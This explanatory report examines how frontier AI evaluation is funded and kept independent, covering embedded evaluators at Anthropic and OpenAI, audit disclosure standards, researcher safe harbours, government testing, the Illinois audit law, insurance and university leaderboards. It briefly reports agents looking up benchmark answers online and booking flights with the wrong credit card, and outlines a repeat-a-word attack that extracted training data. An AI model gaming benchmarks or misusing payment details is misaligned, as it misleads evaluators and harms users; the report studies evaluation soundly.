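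EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". In September, Apollo had published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and it used that right during its four-month stay at OpenAI. Fear of losing access evidently did not keep it from speaking, though it remains to be seen whether OpenAI will invite it back.

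### What evaluation reports disclose

Readers can allow for limits like these only if the report mentions them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard way to do so. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the field and identified six kinds of context that a report should give:

- who the auditors are, including their backgrounds and conflicts of interest
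- what the evaluation covered
- which methods they used
- what access and resources they had
- what protected the process from interference
- how others can review or challenge the result

They compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most left out crucial context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and access to the model. They also found little guidance on the subject in existing regulations.

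METR's short summary on Mythos 5.1 discloses more than that. It states that the agreement was unpaid, that most of the evidence came from Anthropic, that METR had the model for ten days and that Anthropic could edit the text. Each of these facts is a reason to give the result less weight, which is probably why less candid authors leave such facts out.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, turns a similar idea into minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators use the standard's checklist to tell readers what terms they worked under. Transluce plans to do this in its report on OpenAI, and to list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Without these disclosures, readers can't tell whether an evaluator left out a question because it seemed unimportant or because the developer wouldn't allow it.

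In its September 2026 letter, the forum asked for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, a phrase that is vague unless a standard defines it. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for setting the standard too low.

His best example is the METR reviewer who was talking with Anthropic about a job, which the checklist did not cover. The forum could easily fix this by asking about jobs held in the past few years and any current job talks. Disclosure alone may not be enough for current talks, though, because someone hoping for an offer next month has a stronger reason to please the company than someone who left it two years ago. The group can usually give the job seeker's part of the review to a colleague. A long ban on former employees would do more harm, since it would exclude much of the field's expertise.

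Ownership by a competitor, as with Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, needs a different rule. The checklist could include whether an investor has a board seat, access to results or a say in which projects the evaluator accepts. A small stake may matter very little if the investor has none of these.

His objection about donors' investments is the weakest of his objections when applied to a single report, because a donor who funds METR's general budget may not know which model METR is reviewing. Those investments matter more across the field, but a checklist attached to one report is poorly suited to addressing that problem.

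### Access that a developer can withdraw

A more basic objection is that even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest has no power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

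Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rule. AI evaluation is probably too small a field for a rule that strict, but METR could still keep the staff with the closest ties off a particular review.

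Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work. That was enough to find that "less than two" meant 1.97, but not to check everything a large company does. The six METR employees at Anthropic are a clear improvement in staffing, although Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also warned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

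Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. A bank can't expel a supervisor for writing a harsh report, because the supervisor's power comes from the law. METR is in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation and can't demand a document, delay a release or fine the company. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore overstates METR's authority.

But an evaluator without authority can still inform people who have it, such as legislators, customers and the company's own board. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate in May and that its models might have crossed a warning threshold in November. Gyges's "No" is too strong if a check includes making a company answer for what it has published, but it is harder to dismiss if a check means stopping the company from doing something dangerous. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low,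 so Anthropic had no strong reason to remove METR over either one. Nobody yet knows what a developer would do if an embedded evaluator concluded that its next model was too dangerous to release.

A contract could make an evaluator less dependent on a developer without giving the evaluator any legal power. The developer could agree to a fixed term, such as two years, and to explain publicly any decision to end it early. The evaluator could keep the right to finish its report from material it had already seen. Anthropic or OpenAI could still withdraw access under those terms, but doing so would raise suspicion that the company would want to avoid. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could leave without anyone noticing.

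### Researchers who have no agreement

Most people who test AI systems have no arrangement with a developer. They open an ordinary account and look for faults, which may mean trying to make the model do things that the developer's terms forbid. The developer's automated filters may not be able to distinguish a researcher who asks how to make a weapon from someone who wants to make one.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers risk losing their accounts, and some also fear a lawsuit, so they may avoid a topic or keep quiet about what they find. The artist Reid Southen, for example, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Companies' access programmes for researchers didn't solve the problem, because each company chose who took part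 and could favour people it expected to be friendly.

The paper proposes two protections. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting faults responsibly. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. A developer could provide this by letting an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a clear explanation and an appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

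Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions, because fear of a lawsuit can keep them from publishing and losing an account can stop a study halfway through. The main objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. That is a good reason to vet applicants and require careful handling of dangerous results, but the company under study doesn't have to do the vetting.

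US law only partly helps evaluators. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Developers could therefore still ban researchers' accounts.

A year after the first proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommended that researchers report flaws on a standard form that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw. It also called for developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws, legal protection for the people who submit them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a researcher who tells only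 the first company leaves users of the second exposed.

Computer security has used similar methods for decades, and AI researchers have sometimes borrowed them. In 2023, a team found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal passages of its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI in August and published about 90 days later. This gave OpenAI time to respond but no power to delay publication indefinitely, which is better for the public than the terms in many evaluators' contracts.

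Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. By early 2024, several had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding ways to steal data, but these often didn't cover research into bias or harmful answers. Some also kept the right to decide what counted as good faith. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for a single method that defeats its safeguards across many dangerous subjects. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a similar attack on its protections against biological misuse.

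These rewards show that developers will pay outsiders to break some of their safeguards. But both programmes began with researchers the company had invited or approved, and each covered a narrow set of flaws. OpenAI's participants, who could earn $25,000 for proving that a safeguard failed, also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. They therefore needed OpenAI's permission to tell anyone how the safeguard had failed.

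## Government money, required audits and insurance

Donors can lose interest in testing and developers can withdraw an invitation to test, but governments can create steadier demand by testing models with their own staff, paying outsiders to do it, or requiring developers by law to get an audit. An insurer can have a similar effect to such a law if it charges more to cover unaudited developers.

### Governments that run their own tests

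Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). To maintain the institute's existing work, DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million on 23 October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This equals two years of spending at the planned £60 million a year.

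At October's exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million. That single-year amount is more than all the commitments METR announced in August, but less than half of Anthropic's yearly share of the Accenture deal.

The money is fairly secure, though ministers can move it. DSIT calls its figures a guide and keeps the right to cut programmes that don't deliver as expected. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate of the department, so its staff work for a government that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package that included the October money as a way both to help British AI firms grow and to protect the public.

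The same package includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is up to twice the state's contribution. The lab and the institute are separate budget items, but ministers who rely on the two developers for the lab may be less keen for the institute to publish a damning report about either company.

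The institute began without legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Legal powers would make it less dependent on developers' consent, but developers might share less with a body that could punish them.

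The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, before most of the centre's current work, Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's planned annual budget. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the predecessor that year. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

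CAISI has been more exposed to politics than the British institute. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump cancelled that policy, and CAISI replaced Biden's safety institute, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 under which developers can choose to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release.

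An official told Axios that the White House finished its framework for this voluntary testing by its deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would see the details. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help someone who wants that knowledge. It is harder to see why the public can't know which risks the government tests for, or what happens when a model does badly.

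Even mandatory government testing might not stop a dangerous release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The institute points out that the agency's capacity would therefore limit how well such a rule works. If developers finished six models in a season and CAISI had the staff to test only four, the other two could legally be released untested.

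### Contracts and grants

A government that lacks the staff to test AI systems can pay for outside help. It can use a contract to buy the specific test it wants, or a grant to support work that researchers have proposed, though a grant gives it less control over the result.

The British institute pays for some outside work through grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The maximum grant, about $268,000 at October's exchange rate, is slightly less than Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for the most basic audit. These grants can pay for a new testing method but not a thorough examination of a large developer.

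The European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, relies more on contracts. In 2025, it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, split into six parts. Five covered particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. METR is among the groups with a contract.

€9 million is not much for a whole continent, but unlike donations, these contracts could let evaluators examine a model even if its developer disliked their last report. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

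In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to develop tests: a government can write them itself, write them with a contractor or give a third party a grant to write them, or the AI company can write its own. They use nine criteria in two steps, first to judge who is capable of developing a test and then who is suitable. The second step matters because the AI company is often the most capable but also has the clearest conflict of interest.

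This approach gives different answers for different risks. A test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge, so a government or a contractor with security clearance should write it. A test for unfair treatment of job applicants needs no secrets and benefits from open criticism, so grants are a good way to fund it. The developer may be the only organisation able to write a test that runs every day during training, in which case outsiders should at least check the test. The organisation that writes a test doesn't have to run it. For example, a government could design the nuclear weapons test and let several evaluators use it under secure conditions.

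### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York already had laws on AI safety and transparency, but Illinois went further by requiring an outsider to check whether developers comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

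The engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text passed by one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly, applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that reaches this size after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

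The process has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes control.
2. The developer hires and pays an auditor with access to people who understand frontier AI safety.
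3. The auditor sees everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can make it read them on site and restrict note-taking.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses internal controls. It must also name its staff, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain its methods.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

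Under the independence rules, neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, for example, it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could. Accenture is a harder case because it sells services based on Anthropic's models, and the bill doesn't define "financial interest". A court might have to decide whether a business partnership counts.

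Under the Illinois bill, the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one the next year. This is close to the old system in Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors and got false reports. Illinois has better disclosure, and its auditors have more to lose than the small firms in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't include random assignment of auditors or surprise repeat checks.

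The state could add both fairly cheaply. The bill already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. With an amendment, Illinois could use the same kind of fee to pay a second auditor to repeat part of one audit each year, without telling anyone in advance which audit.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips its audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and only the attorney general can sue. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in late August, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A second-level audit would cost at least as much as the largest first fine, so the law depends mainly on developers not wanting a public record of breaking it. That concern may be enough to make a company that sells to banks and governments comply.

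### The EU Code and the White House Accord

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). It makes exceptions, including for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The exception for unsuccessful searches could become a loophole if evaluators remain scarce.

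Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act is binding either way. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show this by other means.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but no law requires them to follow it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. A committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

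Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their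 work.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, for large frontier developers | No, but the AI Act behind it is | No |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of the developer's compliance | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | External auditor or evaluator assesses internal controls |
| Timing | Duty starts 1 January 2028 | Signatories began joining in 2025 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
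| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

For a company with $65 billion in revenue, a 3 percent fine is nearly $2 billion, about 650 times the largest Illinois fine. The EU therefore has by far the strongest penalty, but its Code concerns evaluations of models, while Illinois requires something closer to an audit of the whole company.

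The accord's one advantage is that its signatories should have auditors a full year before the Illinois duty begins. But four weeks is very little time to choose a good auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI may name evaluators they already work with. That would meet the deadline without creating new demand for testing.

### What a serious audit would cover

A law that requires an audit leaves open how much the auditor has to do. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. For each, the auditor would assess the company against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

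They want audits to look at the whole company because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous if the company stores it insecurely or ignores warnings from its staff. The auditor would examine computing hardware and management as well as software.

The table sets out their four levels of assurance, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in more detail.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Position in January 2026 |
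|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about one system | The best of existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
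| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help most readers, who can't tell a two-week review from a six-month investigation when both are described as "independently audited". The Illinois bill leaves a gap by not specifying a level. The access it grants would support an AAL-2 audit, but a developer could probably satisfy the bill with something closer to AAL-1.

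According to Brundage and colleagues, assessments in early 2026 that relied only on public access rarely showed a test's exact conditions, whether its results would hold elsewhere, or whether someone had softened a bad finding. Evaluators with deeper access usually worked under individual contracts that the public couldn't read.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion expire when those conditions change. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards in March and the company replaced its monitoring software in April, the approval would lapse until someone checked the new software. Without such a rule, a yearly audit like Illinois's could be wrong for eleven months.

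### How insurance could pay for audits

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has its own reason to want them prevented. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a harm that costs $50 million. On average, the insurer will pay out

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

a year. If it adds 30 percent for costs and profit, the premium is $1.3 million. Now suppose that audited developers have only a 1 percent chance of such an accident. Their premium falls to $650,000, so an audit saves the developer $650,000 a year. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, this would pay for an audit at the lowest assurance level but not for one at the second. Insurance might therefore create many basic audits and few deep ones, unless the possible losses were much larger.

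The discount can make sense for an insurer even if audits don't make anyone safer. Careful developers expect to pass and are more willing to let an auditor in, so an insurer that favors developers who agree to an audit can save money by getting customers who are more likely to be careful already.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the specialist firm Armilla began offering AI liability insurance with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents. These products mostly suit businesses that use or sell AI tools and could lose money if a tool gives a customer a wrong answer or fails at a task.

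Other insurers are moving away from the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly. If ordinary policies exclude AI, a developer has to buy special cover, and the insurer can ask for an audit first. Insurers whose policies include AI without mentioning it may carry the risk for years without asking about it. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, but the argument for clarity applies to its competitors too.

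### Harms that insurers can't price

Insurers set prices by counting past claims. A car insurer sees thousands of accidents a year and can quickly tell whether drivers with a certain kind of brake have fewer. AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If each of five developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, one would happen about every 200 years. If audits halved the risk, one would happen about every 400 years, and no insurer could tell from its claims whether the audits had worked.

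Correlated losses are another problem for insurers. Consider an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all at once, the average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would have to keep $1 billion available or exclude the shared fault from its policies. The second case is plausible because businesses around the world rely on models from a handful of developers.

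Some harms would also cost more than the company that caused them could pay. A developer with $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to insure against the last $450 billion. Nuclear power has the same problem. American law makes reactor operators buy private insurance, requires them to share the cost of larger accidents and limits their total liability. A similar law for AI could require audits as a condition of the liability limit, but taxpayers or victims would then bear any losses above it.

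A developer will also insure only against losses that a court could make it pay. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop for other safety duties, and warns against giving developers blanket protection from it. If Congress granted that protection, developers would have much less reason to insure against those harms, and any audits that insurers required would disappear too.

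Insurance therefore seems better suited to everyday failures, such as an AI agent that deletes a client's files. These happen often enough for insurers to count them, and rarely affect every customer on the same day. The risks of loss of control or a bioweapon attack call for public testing or a legal duty to test, because no premium can reflect them well.

### Box-ticking, scarce auditors and the power of large developers

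NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether developers comply with their own standards. Such audits can turn into paperwork. A developer that promises two weeks of tests for biological risks passes after two weeks, while one that promises six weeks fails after five, despite testing more. Developers may learn to promise less. Still, a written promise is of little use if nobody checks it, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting a process to showing that it works. The best fix would be a public minimum for the frameworks, so that a developer would fail if it promised too little.

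Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be strict even with a client they wanted to keep.

Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether enough qualified auditors exist. During the Illinois debate, State Representative Daniel Didech pointed to a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and to the large accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Brundage and colleagues list growing the pool of audit providers quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges they identify.

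The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so yearly audits at $1 million each would create a market of only about $5 million. Few firms would train specialists for a market that small, and accounting firms might send people who know how to check procedures but not how a model could deceive its monitors. The institute suggests a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry at this scale. That seems right for the most dangerous risks, although a government team could lose its funding after an election. The best arrangement may be a public team with its own budget and a few private groups that can repeat its work.

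Large developers could also use these rules to protect themselves from competitors. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that smaller labs objected to the White House's secret testing framework, and critics warned that the government might be giving some companies a head start. A company that has seen the tests can prepare for them months before its rivals. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight by civilians. She wants this work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

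Illinois avoids part of this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above that line 0.2 percent of its revenue, which is unlikely to put it out of business. Large developers have more influence over the standards. Concerns raised by Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Developers must also explain in their frameworks how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices. If no public body writes standards before 2028, Illinois auditors may judge the largest developers by rules that those developers wrote together.

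## University evaluation labs

A university lab can test any AI model sold to the public and publish the results without a contract or an invitation from the developer. A professor with tenure is unlikely to lose a job over a result that embarrasses a large company, and other researchers review the method before a conference accepts the paper. Universities also employ doctors, lawyers and linguists, who can spot faults that a computer scientist would miss. But grants usually pay for new research, while a test needs funding for as long as people rely on it.

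### How a lab makes a test

A typical project starts with a grant from a government agency or a foundation. The grant pays students and perhaps an engineer, who choose the tasks, write the software and run the models. AI developers often donate credits for using their models. After the team publishes a paper and a website with the results, someone has to keep adding new models to the website.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper on Stanford's HELM project, reports tests of 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 main kinds of task. The tests measured accuracy and six other qualities, including bias and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Commercial developers gave Stanford enough credits to test their models. Anthropic also let Stanford test models that were not on sale, as did Microsoft jointly with Nvidia. Stanford left out Google's PaLM because it couldn't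 get access.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests AI agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They found that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online and that others booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also reported results that a company charging by the token has little reason to publicise. Letting a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and on one browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40 percent, while another scored 42 percent for $171.

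Princeton University's *HAL* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes as funders. OpenAI and Google donated credits. Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences also fund Epoch AI, so some university testing depends on the same donors as the nonprofits.

HAL's paper has 31 authors, but the website lists only nine of them at Princeton. Most of the others are at other universities, and a few are at Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Academic credit helps a lab assemble a team this large, since many contributors want to be named on the paper. HELM relied heavily on one Stanford engineer, Yifan Mai, its lead maintainer according to SCAI's *Yifan Mai* (2025). Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / yifanmai issue stats* counts 547 sets of changes that Mai submitted to HELM's code by July 2025.

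### What a study costs

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. The bill for running the models is

cost = models × tasks × repeats × price per run.

HAL made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That works out at about 2,414 runs per model, counting the extra runs for models tested at more than one reasoning setting or with different supporting software:

9 × 2,414 × 1 × $1.84 ≈ $40,000.

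HAL ran most evaluations only once to save money. On its 50-task programming test, the leading entry scored 72 percent and the next two scored 68 percent, a difference of two tasks. A second run could easily reverse the order.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent is dependable. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60 percent on one attempt to 25 percent when agents had to succeed in all eight attempts. Running every HAL attempt eight times would cost about $320,000.

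The price per run depends mostly on the length of the task. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) describes a decision-making experiment in which eight models were given short questions, and *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests AI on research with an artificial medical database. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers.

| Study | Runs | Cost | Average per run |
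|---|---|---|---|
| *The Paradox of Robustness*, main experiment | 16,564 | $5.35 | $0.0003 |
| *DrugTargetWorld* | 540 | $517 | $0.96 |
| HAL | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| PaperBench, one agent (Hugging Face's estimate) | 20 | about $9,500 | $475 |

Costs can rise faster than the length of the task, because an agent often rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step task makes the model read

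1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens,

and a 40-step task makes it read 820,000. Twice as many steps therefore cost almost four times as much, although many developers charge less for text that the model has recently read. At four times the price per run, HAL's study would cost $160,000 with single attempts and $1.28 million with eight.

Falling model prices could lower these costs. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent after release. The same cut across all models would reduce HAL's bill to $8,000, or $64,000 with eight repeats. If tasks also became four times as expensive to run, the single-attempt bill would be $32,000, not far below the original $40,000.

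Newer models can also score higher and cost less to test. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68.5 percent for $562, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month later, scored 74.5 percent for $178. A leaderboard benefits less from these savings than most users do, because it has to include the newest models even when they are expensive.

A lab can also run fewer tasks. According to Hugging Face, researchers got nearly the same HELM ranking with 1/200 to 1/100 of the computing. For agents, the best published method reduces the work only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, so running HAL with eight repeats would still cost more than $90,000.

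None of these figures includes salaries. HAL's $40,000 is about a sixth of the lowest base salary METR advertises for a researcher. Model fees can be too high for a student working alone, but an established lab probably spends more on people's time than on model fees.

### Upkeep after the paper

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software when they have time, but they add no new results to the leaderboards and no longer support research collaborations. The old results remain online, but the tests depend on outside services, and some will stop working as those services change.

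HAL has also stopped adding models. In October 2025, its team planned to keep testing updated models over the next two years, but by April 2026 it had paused this testing to work on measuring reliability. In November 2026, the newest of the leading models on HAL's front page was Claude Opus 4.5, then about a year old.

The pause makes scientific sense because more single attempts would mostly add noisy numbers. It also suits a university lab, which can publish a new measure of reliability more easily than an updated table of results.

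Kapoor and colleagues describe how much work goes into keeping such a table accurate. One company replaced a model with a newer version under the same name, so earlier and later results were not comparable. OpenAI's newer models dropped a setting that many agents relied on. A bug in the software that recorded costs took months to fix. The team also spent $1,000 testing agents on an airline benchmark before discovering that the benchmark's official code gave the agents examples from the test.

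The marking needs checking too. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent with automatic marking and 95.5 percent after the team checked the answers by hand.

Some leaderboards get a steadier income by becoming companies, as Arena did after starting at Berkeley. A funder could instead pay one engineer to maintain a university's leaderboard for several years. Mai's record at HELM suggests one person can do a large share of this work.

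### Gifts and company partners

Donated credits can affect which models a lab tests, so developers that donate may get fuller results than those that don't. HAL left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its most expensive browsing benchmark because the tests would have cost about $20,000. Anthropic's standard spending limit was $5,000 a month, so the tests would also have taken four months without special approval. The model's high price was the main obstacle, but donated credits could have removed it, and Anthropic is not among the companies HAL thanks for credits.

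The credits don't seem to have led to lenient treatment of OpenAI. The paper that thanks the company also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose what its reasoning settings mean, which makes fair comparisons harder.

Partnerships can create a more direct conflict of interest. Stanford built its Arabic leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model ranked first, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) makes every question and answer public so others can check the scores, but those records don't show whether Arabic.AI influenced the choice of benchmarks. In June 2026, Stanford disclosed that a bug had affected the first version of the leaderboard.

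A company that only uses AI has less at stake in how models rank than one that builds them. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), which tests models on very long documents, was done in partnership with the luxury-goods group LVMH. A Stanford programme for companies that support its AI institute funded the work.

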